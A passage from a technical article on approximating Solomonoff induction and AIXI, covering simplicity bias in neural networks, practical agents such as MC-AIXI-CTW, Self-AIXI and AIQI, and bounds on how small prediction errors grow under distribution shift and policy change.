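where I measures how much the code of p reveals about the data beyond what q already reveals. A predictor with next year's football results written into its code could beat M, but nobody today could write that code except by luck.

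If q contains a model's training data, this error bound makes the fair comparison exact. But it applies to an uncomputable learner, not to a neural network. For networks, Ebtekar and colleagues offer only what they call preliminary evidence. They point out that training data can't fully explain why networks do well on new inputs, even when the data come from random programs, because many functions fit the same data. The architecture or the training method must already favour functions that also work on new inputs.

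### Counting the weights that give the same predictions

A bias toward simple functions may arise because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. A simple function leaves more weights free to vary, so more of the possible settings compute it, much as more long strings begin with a short program than with a long one. Singular learning theory studies how this affects Bayesian learning. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) uses this theory to derive an error bound for networks that predict yes-or-no labels.

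The learner starts with every setting within some range equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Choose any setting w, and let V be the fraction of settings that match its log-probabilities to within ε bits on every possible input. Over N examples, the learner's expected loss satisfies

Loss(learner) ≤ Loss(w) + log₂(1/V) + Nε.

Suppose one setting in 2^1000 matches w to within 0.001 bits per example. Over 100,000 examples, the learner then loses at most 1,100 bits more than w, or 0.011 bits per example. The proof is the dominance argument with volume in place of program length. It doesn't assume that later examples resemble earlier ones, so the bound still holds if a classifier learns from photographs of animals outdoors and then classifies photographs of animals indoors.

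The bound compares the learner with other networks, not with all programs. Extending it to programs would take two further results, which Bushnaq states as conjectures. The first is that a mixture of programs with limited length, time and memory predicts about as well as the Bayesian network learner, which is plausible because programs can simulate networks. The second is the converse, that the network learner predicts about as well as the mixture. A strong form of the claim needs this second conjecture, but Bushnaq thinks it is false for many architectures. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but Bushnaq had trouble proving this because unused weights interfere with the calculation.

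The argument also needs a link to real training, which isn't Bayesian. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, discusses an earlier version of Bushnaq's argument. Dmitry Vaintrob objects that gradient descent finds only solutions it can reach through small improvements, and gives the parity problem as an example. In one version, the input has 100 bits and the answer is whether an odd number of 1s appear in some secret subset of them. It takes about 100 bits to specify the subset, so Solomonoff induction would make little more than 100 mistakes, and ordinary linear algebra also solves the problem quickly. But a guess that is wrong about even one member of the subset gives the right answer only half the time, no better than a completely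 wrong guess, so gradient descent gets almost no indication of how to change the weights.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

There is good evidence that many networks have some bias towards simplicity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites work showing that the probability of a random network computing a particular function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, as the weights 2^(−K) do. With this bias, even drawing networks at random until one fits the training data would generalise, because that network would most likely compute a simple rule. However, the paper also notes that a "chaotic" regime weakens the bias and harms generalisation.

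According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), transformers have a simplicity bias too. Several of the studies it reviews use computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, and these can miss patterns. For instance, a file-compression program can barely compress the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a more direct connection for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Developers commonly use weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. If the weights can only be multiples of some step δ, up to a fixed maximum, the smallest network that computes a function of complexity K satisfies

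Σ (wᵢ/δ)² ≈ K / log₂ K

when K is large. For a complexity of 2^20 bits, or about a million, the sum is about 52,000, which is what 52,000 weights of size δ would give. The logarithm appears because the positions of the non-zero weights also carry information.

The result holds only for the smallest possible network. No training method can always find that network, because its size would give an estimate of K, and no algorithm can estimate K accurately for every function. Musat also thinks a Bayesian learner with a standard prior over weights is unlikely to match the universal prior.

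*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects to calling small weights "simple" without further argument. The same function can need large or small weights depending on how the network is written, so treating small weights as simple is a substantive assumption about which models are good. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether simplicity explains even M's success. M's convergence theorem depends on dominance, and we can define the same class of predictors using biased coin tosses, which make a program's probability depend on more than its length. Even a network biased towards simple functions would therefore lack M's guarantee unless it also gave some probability to every computable pattern. The parity problem suggests that gradient descent can fail to find even a simple pattern.

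### Human text, fixed depth and a single set of weights

Training a network to lower log loss moves its predictions towards the mixture that produced its training data, and human text is not a sample from the universal prior. Choosing a universal machine on which human text has short programs is a weak reply to this objection. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any distribution favours "simple" objects in some language, so the same reply would make every predictor a Solomonoff predictor. A better reply is that M would also predict human text after being conditioned on a trillion words of it. M and the network could then agree closely on ordinary text and still differ on patterns that are rare in the training data, where only M has a guarantee.

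Fixed depth is also a problem, because M includes programs that run for far more steps per symbol than a transformer has layers. Shortcuts sometimes help. Young and Witbrock cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that transformers can reproduce T steps of a finite automaton in a number of steps proportional to log T. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate results and reads them back, is a more general remedy. Musat cites proofs that it lets a transformer run any program, even with weights of fixed precision. But the proofs assume unlimited room for the intermediate text, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

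Solomonoff induction also keeps every program that fits the data, while gradient descent ends with one set of weights. Suppose two rules fit the data equally well, are equally likely to be right, and disagree about the next bit. A mixture that gives each rule a weight of one half has a log loss of one bit. A network that assigns 99% probability to one rule's prediction has an average log loss of 3.3 bits.

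This objection is stronger against the claim about training than against the claim about how a trained model uses its prompt. Grau-Moya and colleagues showed that a single set of weights can produce the forecasts of a mixture when their largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian mixture over Markov sources. However, that network had trained on samples from that mixture, and nobody has shown that a language model matches the universal mixture.

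### Remaining gaps in current models

Genewein and colleagues name three practical limitations of current models: continual learning, tasks with very long contexts, and robust planning. The first two directly affect prediction. Solomonoff induction learns from every symbol and uses the whole history for each prediction. A language model with frozen weights learns only from its context, and loses what it learned when the context is cleared.

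Genewein and colleagues have not dropped any of the three in response to progress in 2026. They cite AI work from as late as that autumn, including the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This is impressive evidence that AI systems can complete long tasks, but it doesn't show that the model itself has become a continual learner. A system can do such work by saving notes to files, dividing up the job and running tests, without any lasting change to the model's weights. They also leave open how far such surrounding software, or further training with rewards, supplies the planning that AIXI does explicitly.

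## How can an approximate predictor be turned into an approximation of AIXI?

A predictor forecasts what comes next, but an agent also has to decide what to do. It needs a model of how the world responds to its actions and a way to choose among those actions. In the AIXI equation, the sum over programs is the model, and the alternating max and Σ select the action. Practical designs replace the sum over programs with a smaller mixture. Instead of considering every possible future, they search a sample of futures, predict the agent's own later behaviour, or predict the total reward that follows each action.

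### Planning with a mixture of trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. Its model is a version of Context Tree Weighting, the algorithm Grau-Moya and colleagues used to compute an exact mixture to compare with their networks. Each hypothesis is a tree that assigns a probability to the next bit based on at most the last D bits of the history. There are roughly 2^(2^D) such trees, yet the algorithm averages over all of them in time proportional to D.

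It can do this because the average has a recursive form, which *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, sets out. At each node, half the weight goes to stopping there and half to splitting on one more bit:

P(node) = ½ × P(bits counted together) + ½ × P(branch 0) × P(branch 1).

At each leaf, a tree predicts the next bit by counting. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it assigns probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) that the next bit is 1.

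Suppose the reward always equals the action, and the agent has taken actions 0, 1, 0, 1 and received rewards 0, 1, 0, 1. A tree that ignores the action gives these rewards a probability of 3/128, while a tree that splits on the action gives them 18/128. Each tree started with a weight of 1/2, so the second now has a weight of 6/7. The mixture gives a reward of 1 a probability of 0.79 after action 1 and 0.21 after action 0, so the agent already has a good reason to choose action 1. The trees use the agent's actions as context, but their weights are updated only on how well they predict the rewards.

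Calculating every possible future is too slow even for small tasks. In a maze with four actions and 16 observations, looking eight steps ahead means considering 64^8, or about 3 × 10^14, futures. MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Start from the present and move through the futures already explored, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing the world's responses from the model.
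2. On reaching a new situation, add it to the search tree.
3. Take random actions from there until the planning horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every action along the path.

The rule in step 1 picks the action with the highest total of average reward and a bonus. The bonus is C√(ln n / k) when the search has visited the situation n times and tried the action there k times. After 100 visits, an action with 4 tries gets a bonus of 1.07C and one with 96 tries gets 0.22C. The search therefore spends most of its time on promising actions but keeps checking the others. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that the full calculation would give.

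Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks, each learned from scratch. The table shows what it needed to play eight of them almost optimally on a workstation with eight processor cores. The last column gives the score with a simpler planner, which compares the possible first actions and assumes random play afterwards.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
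|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
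| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Tree search made a big difference only in the extended tiger task, where one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door, so it has to plan several steps in order. The other tasks mostly tested whether the agent could learn an accurate model. Learning was sometimes slow, and the agent needed five million cycles for Kuhn poker even though the game uses a deck of only three cards.

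The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could observe only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

MC-AIXI-CTW differs from AIXI in how far ahead it plans and how it explores. AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its future reward. MC-AIXI-CTW looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead in these tests, often too few for that benefit to appear, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random most of the time at first and gradually less often.

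The other difference from AIXI is that the agent considers only a narrow class of models. More simulations bring it closer to the best plan for its model, but they can't add a hypothesis that the class lacks. For example, if a lever gives a reward only when the number of 1s in the whole history is even, no tree of limited depth can represent the rule. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

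### Widening the class of models

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) lets each node of a tree branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, instead of on one recent bit. The question "Is the number of 1s so far even?" would solve the lever problem. The recursion still works, so averaging over all trees built from D questions takes time proportional to D. But someone has to supply a large set of questions to start with. The agent tests random subsets of this set and keeps the questions that most often help to identify situations where a particular reward is likely.

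That selection happens once, at the start. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) designed an agent that accepts new models from a person while it is running and drops old ones when it runs out of room. A new model has no record, so the agent treats it as if it had predicted past rewards as well as the whole mixture. Suppose the mixture has lost 20 bits. In the simplest version, a new model with a starting weight of 2^(−2) enters with a weight of 2^(−22). An older model with the same starting weight that has lost 30 bits has a weight of 2^(−32), about a thousandth as much.

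Both teams tested their agents on controlling epidemics that spread through large networks of contacts. The 2022 agent performed well, and the later one adapted quickly when it received better models.

The later agent simplifies planning as well as learning. Each model comes with its own policy, and the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted average value over the models, assuming that each model's policy will take over afterwards. This can make the agent undervalue information. In the earlier two-button example, AIXI presses the risky button first, because that is worth 0.93 and playing safe is worth 0.8. If each model's policy is the best one for that model, pressing the safe button first is worth 1.4 if program A is running, since A's policy presses the risky button next, and 0.8 if B is running. The weighted average is 1.0, so the agent presses the safe button. The calculation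 assumes that the agent will know in the second cycle which program is running, although pressing the safe button doesn't reveal this.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

AIXI replans from scratch at every step and discards most of the work. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero keep some of it by training a network to predict the moves their search finds. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) takes this idea further with Self-AIXI, which does not search over plans at all.

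Self-AIXI keeps a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies. The policy mixture is its self-model, which it updates on its past actions and uses to predict its future ones. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as the self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This action is usually a small improvement on the predicted behaviour, and the self-model learns from it, so later estimates assume better behaviour.

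The two-button game shows how this can work and how it can get stuck. Suppose the agent plays many rounds, with A running in a third of them and B in the rest, and already has an accurate model of the game. At first its self-model predicts a random second press. The agent therefore estimates that pressing the risky button first is worth 0.70 and pressing the safe button first is worth 0.77, so it presses the safe button twice. The self-model learns this habit, and the estimate for starting with the safe button rises to 0.8. But the agent never observes what it would do after pressing the risky button. Unless the self-model generalises from other situations, the estimate for starting with the risky button stays at 0.70, and the agent never discovers the better plan.

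Occasional random presses solve the problem. After a risky first press, the agent sees which program is running and makes the right second press. The self-model learns to predict this, so the estimate for the risky press rises to almost 0.93 and the agent switches to it.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, on the histories that Self-AIXI generates, under two conditions:

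- **The class of policies must contain Self-AIXI's own policy.** This is a grain-of-truth condition, and Catt and colleagues did not construct a class that meets it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) does so with the reflective oracles described earlier.
- **The agent must be "sensible off-policy".** Roughly, its shortfall from optimal play must not be much larger after an action it rejects than along the path it follows. If each reward counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, it can be only about 5% larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases.

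The second condition in effect assumes that the agent won't get stuck as it did in the example. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee replaced this condition with a small, constant rate of random exploration. They proved that Self-AIXI then gets within any chosen distance of optimal play if the rate is low enough, though the proof still requires the agent's policy to be in the class.

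Catt and colleagues tested only part of the idea. They kept MC-AIXI-CTW's tree search but replaced the random actions in step 3 with a self-model. After 10,000 steps, the average reward in the cheese maze was 1.08 with the self-model and −1.0 without it. The self-model also helped in the tiger and grid tasks, but made no significant difference in Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors. Each comparison was a single run. Both agents still searched, so the results don't show how well Self-AIXI would do without a search.

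### Predicting the return

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to estimate the value of its actions. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, removes that model too and directly predicts each action's return, which is the total reward over the next H steps, with later rewards counting for less. AIQI rounds returns to M levels and predicts the probability of each level. It usually takes the action with the highest average predicted return, but with a small probability it acts at random.

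The return for an action isn't known until H steps later, which makes ordinary sequence prediction awkward. If H is 10, at step 100 the return from step 95 still depends on rewards up to step 104. AIQI therefore writes returns into the history only at regular intervals of at least H steps. At step 100, it could use the returns from steps 90, 80, 70 and so on, which are all complete. At step 101, it would use a second predictor with the returns from steps 91, 81, 71 and so on. AIQI needs ten such predictors in this example.

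The returns also depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions. The proof therefore makes another grain-of-truth assumption, that the predictors' hypotheses include the true probabilities of the returns AIQI's own behaviour produces. Reflective oracles can again satisfy this assumption, but no ordinary program has access to one.

Given this assumption, AIQI is strong asymptotically ε-optimal. In every environment in the class, with probability one, its expected future reward eventually comes within ε of the best it could still achieve and stays there. For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the theorem's conditions allow a random action at most once in 1,000 steps on average. They also require at least 1,000 levels of return, and they are met with a horizon of 66 steps and an interval of 104. AIXI and every other policy that never acts at random fail this standard on a broad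 class of environments when ε is below one quarter. Like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, this one doesn't limit how long the agent takes to get within ε, and it doesn't count reward lost in a trap.

Kim and Lee compared a practical version, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for a given amount of running time because it doesn't search. But it also used far more experience, with runs of 100,000 steps against 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. That trade-off makes sense in a fast simulator but not for a robot or a medical trial.

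AIQI has a more basic weakness when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose that in a three-move game, playing 1 every time earns a reward of 1, starting with 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other move earns 0.3. The players in the records who start with 1 finish the sequence only 15% of the time. AIQI correctly learns from these records that starting with 1 has earned 0.15 on average, so it starts with another move and earns 0.3. An agent that had learned the rules from the same records could find by planning that playing 1 three times earns more.

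### When the predictor also predicts the actions

Another approach, which may seem simpler, is to train one predictor on complete histories, actions included, and use it to predict what would follow each action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that the ideal version, which uses Solomonoff's M to predict actions and percepts as one sequence, can fail in an environment where the reward always equals the action. For some action sequences, the probability M assigns to the correct reward never becomes reliably high, and its total log loss on the rewards grows without limit.

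AIXI's usual mixture can't fail this way. It contains the hypothesis "the reward equals the action", which predicts every reward correctly and never loses weight for failing to predict the agent's actions. In the joint mixture, each hypothesis also has to predict the actions, so one that predicts them well can gain weight even if it is wrong about their consequences. The usual guarantee for M doesn't rule this out, because it covers only histories generated by a law in the mixture, and AIXI-like agents choose their actions by an uncomputable rule.

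The proof is closely related to the earlier result about predicting selected bits, and normalising M again solves the problem for deterministic worlds, but the question is open for random worlds. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether an agent that planned with M would ever produce one. With a reflective oracle, as in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent's behaviour follows a law in the mixture, so the guarantee holds again for the actions it takes.

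A more ordinary problem arises even if a model trained on transcripts predicts them perfectly. Suppose half of the patients with an illness have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, but the transcripts record only the treatment and the outcome. The table gives the chance of recovery.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
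| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| All patients in the transcripts | 54% | 75% |
| All patients, if an agent chooses without examining them | **70%** | 55% |

The drug helps both groups, but a perfect predictor of the transcripts gives a 54% chance of recovery with it and 75% without it. An agent that chose the action with the better forecast would withhold the drug and lower the recovery rate from 70% to 55%. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people who are very ill, so the forecasts are right for doctors' prescriptions but wrong for an agent that prescribes it without knowing who is ill.

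Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, describes the mistake as treating one's own action as evidence. When the agent prescribes the drug, the predictor raises the probability of a severe case from 50% to 90%, as it should for a doctor's prescription. Ortega's rule is to update the weights of the hypotheses only on what the world does in response:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the observation, given the history and the action.

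The agent's prescription then leaves the probability of a severe case at 50%, and the forecast for the drug is the correct 70%. MC-AIXI-CTW follows the same rule when it uses actions only as context. But applying the rule requires separate hypotheses with separate weights. A network trained on transcripts produces only the final forecast, so there is no simple way to remove the influence of the agent's action afterwards. The bias in this example disappears if the transcripts include the severity and the agent can observe it too. Letting the agent act and training it on the results would also help, since its own choices would not depend on information missing from the record.

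### Language models with search, tools and reinforcement learning

A language model trained only on human text is closer to an imitator than to AIXI. It continues a conversation as the people in its data might, whether or not that leads to a good result. Ortega defines an ideal agent of this kind, which samples its actions from those its hypotheses specify. If the agent sometimes observes demonstrations of the right action, the total divergence between its actions and the demonstrator's is finite. Such an agent can learn to imitate a reward maximiser, but reward isn't part of its definition.

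Search brings a language model closer to MC-AIXI-CTW. A program can use the model to generate several plans and predict the results of each, then carry out the plan with the best predicted results. This system has both parts of an agent, but if its predictions come from human transcripts, they can be biased in the same way as the forecasts about the drug. A search that runs each candidate program and keeps one that passes its tests avoids this problem because it observes the results instead of predicting them. It works only where failed attempts use few resources and can be undone.

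Tools give the model real observations in response to its own actions, such as an error message after it runs some code. The model can use these observations to correct a mistaken forecast, but it still needs a way to choose its next action.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to Self-AIXI and AIQI. The model acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded, so its weights store the benefit of earlier planning or trial and error. After this training, its prediction of what the assistant will write next is also a prediction of its own behaviour, much like Self-AIXI's self-model. Some methods also train a network to predict returns, as AIQI does. Catt and colleagues suggested in 2023 that self-prediction would suit language models well because it turns planning into prediction, which they already do.

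The resemblance is not enough for the proofs to apply to trained networks. They require a Bayesian mixture that includes the agent's true behaviour or returns, and nobody has shown that a trained network contains anything equivalent. AIQI and the repaired version of Self-AIXI also explore forever and learn from every step, which a language model with frozen weights does not.

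## How much does a small approximation error cost?

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction and AIXI apply to an exact Bayesian mixture, which a trained network can at best approximate. Li and Teng worked out how much of the prediction guarantee still holds for an approximation. Suwandi extended their analysis to agents, whose actions determine which of the predictor's mistakes matter.

Both measure the error by η, the KL divergence of the network from the ideal mixture over a whole sequence. This is the network's expected extra log loss on a fresh sequence from its training distribution. The worked numbers below mostly use η = 0.01 bits, which is very strict. A language model that lost an extra 0.001 bits per token would have an η of 100 bits over 100,000 tokens. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) reports experiments on a graph-reasoning task in which the divergence of trained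 networks from their data source grew in proportion to sequence length. For a universal mixture, Suwandi showed that no single computable predictor keeps η below a fixed limit at every length, so η can stay small only up to some chosen length.

### The average cost

Li and Teng prove that if we test the network on environments drawn with the same weights as in training, its total squared error is on average at most η ln 2 higher than the ideal mixture's. For η = 0.01, this is about 0.007 over the entire sequence, which is negligible.

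In the coin example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.9, so the ideal forecast for the first toss is 0.7. This differs from each coin's probability by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04 with either coin. A network that forecasts 0.72 has a squared error of 0.0484 with the fair coin and 0.0324 with the biased one, or 0.0404 on average. The extra 0.0004 is 0.02², the squared distance between the two forecasts.

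The same calculation works at every step, because the ideal forecast is always the weighted average of the probabilities in the environments that remain possible. The average extra loss from the approximation therefore equals the total squared distance between the network's forecasts and the ideal ones. The inequality used in the convergence theorem bounds this total by ln 2 times the KL divergence.

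However, results in individual cases can differ a lot from the average. In the example, the network did worse than the ideal with the fair coin and better with the biased one.

### Large errors in rare environments

For a single environment μ, the limit is much higher. If μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) in the mixture, Li and Teng prove that

total squared error in μ ≤ 1.1 × [K(μ) + η × 2^(K(μ))].

The exact mixture's limit is K(μ) ln 2, or about 14 for an environment of 20 bits. With η = 0.01, the approximation adds 0.01 × 2^20, or about 10,500, to that limit, so a predictor that is almost perfect on average could make thousands of bad forecasts in this environment.

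Li and Teng show how to build such a predictor. Suppose an environment always prints a certain irregular string and then zeros forever, and the ideal mixture gives that string a probability of 2^(−20). The new predictor is identical to the ideal one, except that it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the 10,485 symbols after that string.

The changes hardly matter on the training distribution, where the string appears in about one in a million sequences. When it does appear, each changed forecast adds at most one bit of loss, so together they add at most 10,485/2^20 bits to η, just under 0.01. But in the chosen environment the string appears every time, so each of the 10,485 forecasts has a squared error of ½, for a total of about 5,240.

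To prove that errors of this size are possible in a universal mixture, Li and Teng need strings whose probability under the mixture is close to the weight of the environment that prints them. An ordinary string might be much more probable, because many programs print it. They therefore choose strings that have no short description, and format them so that none is the beginning of another. The mixture's probability for such a string is then within a constant factor of the environment's weight. There are infinitely many of these environments, so no better proof could remove the term η × 2^(K(μ)).

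The two results are consistent because the environment has a weight of only 2^(−20), so an error of 5,240 there adds just 0.005 to the average. One predictor also can't be this bad everywhere. With η = 0.01, the environments where its forecasts differ from the ideal ones by a total of 5,000 or more have a combined weight of at most 1.4 in a million. Li and Teng's theorem means that a predictor could fail in any one of infinitely many environments, and we can't tell which from a low average loss.

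Their bad predictor is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces anything like it. Some separate evidence suggests that the errors of trained networks do fall mostly on rare tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two tokens under a hidden ordering, and the other was a form of addition. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they appeared rarely.

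In Huang and colleagues' simpler experiments with mixtures of regression problems, small networks could represent the rare tasks but didn't learn them. Each rare example moved the weights a little in the right direction, but updates for common tasks undid the change before the next rare example arrived. Larger networks had room for both kinds of task. This fits the theory's picture of a small average error concentrated in rare environments, although Huang and colleagues didn't compare their language models with an exact mixture.

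### When the test tasks differ from the training tasks

Most uses of a predictor fall somewhere between the average over all training tasks and a single worst case. Suppose no environment is more than C times as likely in testing as it was in training. Li and Teng prove that the average excess error, compared with the ideal mixture for the test tasks, is at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²,

which is of order log C + Cη. The log C term would be there even with a perfect copy of the training mixture, because that mixture starts with the wrong weights for the test. The Cη term comes from the approximation. If a history comes up C times as often in testing, any mistake the network makes after that history counts C times as much.

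| How much more likely test tasks can be, C | Limit on the average excess error when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 129 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 7,900 |

With C = 1, the formula gives the average-case result. The last row covers a test on one environment of weight 2^(−20) and gives a slightly tighter version of the single-environment limit. For small C, most of the loss comes from the change of weights. The approximation becomes the main source only when C is large compared with 1/η.

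The result also implies that the choice of universal machine can matter much more when the predictor is approximate. If two machines can simulate each other with interpreters of at most c bits, the weights they give an environment can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. Half of the exponent comes from the change in program length, and the other half from rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. A predictor trained on one machine's mixture and tested on the other's can then have an excess error of order c + 4^c × η. For an exact predictor, only the first term remains. For an approximate predictor with η = 0.01, a 10-bit interpreter already gives the last row of the table, and a 1,000-bit interpreter makes the bound too large to be useful. The usual defence of Solomonoff induction, that the choice of machine matters little in the long run, is therefore much weaker for a network that only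 approximates it.

### Training more on rare tasks

Developers who care about a rare family of tasks can give it a larger share of the training data. If the family makes up a share λ of the data, C is at most 1/λ for tests on that family, however rare it was originally. For example, with η = 0.01, raising a family's share from a natural frequency of one in a million to 1% lowers the limit on its average excess error from 7,900 to 8.9. Grau-Moya and colleagues had suggested combining real data with the output of random programs. Li and Teng's result supports this, because the real tasks then keep a substantial weight among a vast number of artificial ones.

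The same formula applies to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a new task. Mixing in some of the original training data, a practice called replay, helps the model keep its old abilities. If the new task makes up 90% of the fine-tuning data, the limit on the excess error is 0.17 for the new task and 3.2 for the original tasks. If the data is split equally between new and original, the limit is 0.9 for both.

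These calculations take η as given, but the training data can affect how small η gets. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 70 million weights on a mix of web text and 320,000 invented biographies. The network memorised almost nothing from the biographies until they made up more than a quarter of the data. At a share of 20%, it had still memorised almost nothing after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

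Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited capacity. A small network reduces its average loss most by storing common patterns of web text, so it stores biographies only once they are frequent enough to reduce the loss by as much. Li and Teng's limit changes smoothly with λ and doesn't predict such a jump, but it is consistent with one because a network that hasn't stored the biographies has a large η. A developer who raises λ from 1% to 10% expecting a tenfold improvement might get none. One remedy that worked was to include fewer biographies, so that each appeared more often.

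Li and Teng also consider changing what the network is trained to minimise:

- **Separate categories.** Developers can sort the training tasks into categories and reduce the excess loss in whichever category is worst. If the network is within η of the ideal in a category, its average excess error there is at most η ln 2, no matter how rare the category is. The network doesn't need the labels after training. A rare task can still do badly if it belongs to a large category.
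- **Powers of the loss.** Developers can minimise the average square of each sequence's log loss, so that a loss of 100 bits counts 100 times as much as a loss of 10. The penalty for an environment of weight w then grows with √(η/w) instead of η/w. In this case η measures the excess in squared loss, so the numbers are not directly comparable, and there is an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

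Both proposals are theoretical so far.

A small η is also unnecessary for some applications. When a network can generate many answers and a program can check them, only one answer has to be right. Chen and colleagues prove that success then depends on how often the network gives a good answer far too little probability. In their experiments, this could stay rare even when the KL divergence was large and growing with length. KL divergence can even be infinite for a useful predictor, because a network may give zero probability to a rare event that was absent from its training data.

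Li and Teng deal with that problem by measuring closeness in squared error instead, which is always finite for sequences of a fixed length. Their average-case result still holds, with an extra term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. How fast it shrinks depends on the mixture and the sequence length, so the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of how much data is enough.

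### When the predictor guides an agent

An agent's training data come from an earlier policy, perhaps that of human operators or an older version of the agent. Suwandi uses η for the excess log loss on the environment's responses when that earlier policy chooses the actions. The new agent may choose different actions, so it can spend much of its time in situations that were rare in the data.

The policy-coverage factor κ measures this difference. A situation here is a complete history together with the next action. For each situation, divide the probability that the new agent reaches it by the probability that the earlier policy reached it. κ is the largest of these ratios. If the operators pulled a red lever in 1% of sessions and the agent always pulls it, κ is 100. If they never pulled it, κ is infinite. (Chen and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, the probability that a model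 gives to good answers.)

Suwandi proves that the average excess squared error is at most κη ln 2. For a single environment, the limit is of order

K(μ) + κ × η × 2^(K(μ)).

With η = 0.01, K = 20 and κ = 100, the last term is about a million, a hundred times as large as for pure prediction. Suwandi shows that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many computable environments. The construction adds a rare action to Li and Teng's rare string. After the string appears, the earlier policy has a 1% chance of taking a certain action for the rest of the episode, while the new agent always takes it. The history that exposes the bad forecasts is now a hundred times rarer in training, so the predictor can make a hundred times as many bad forecasts for the same η, provided the episode is long enough to contain them.

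Rare tasks and rare actions don't always compound, but they do in this example. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a certain fault, and the agent always pulls a lever that operators pulled in only 1% of training sessions. A warning light then shows whether the machine is faulty, and the agent predicts what happens next. This combination of lever and fault light occurred in one training session in 100,000, but the agent meets it every time it uses a faulty machine. If the predictor errs only in that case, giving a 75% chance to something that happens half the time, η is only 0.000002 bits. Yet on faulty machines the squared error rises by 0.125 in every session.

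Now suppose there is no light, and all machines behave identically until the outcome the agent has to predict. The predictor can't make a mistake that affects only faulty machines, because it has the same history for every machine. Any error after the lever counts in 1% of training sessions, so the multiplier is at most 100. The agent may still fail to predict the fault, but so would the ideal predictor.

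In general, the multiplier for a situation is

(how often the agent reaches the history / how often the earlier policy reached it) × (probability of the task given the history / the task's starting probability).

If an early sign raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the multiplier for the lever is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The two factors multiply whenever the agent's identification of the task and the rare action both come before the prediction, in either order.

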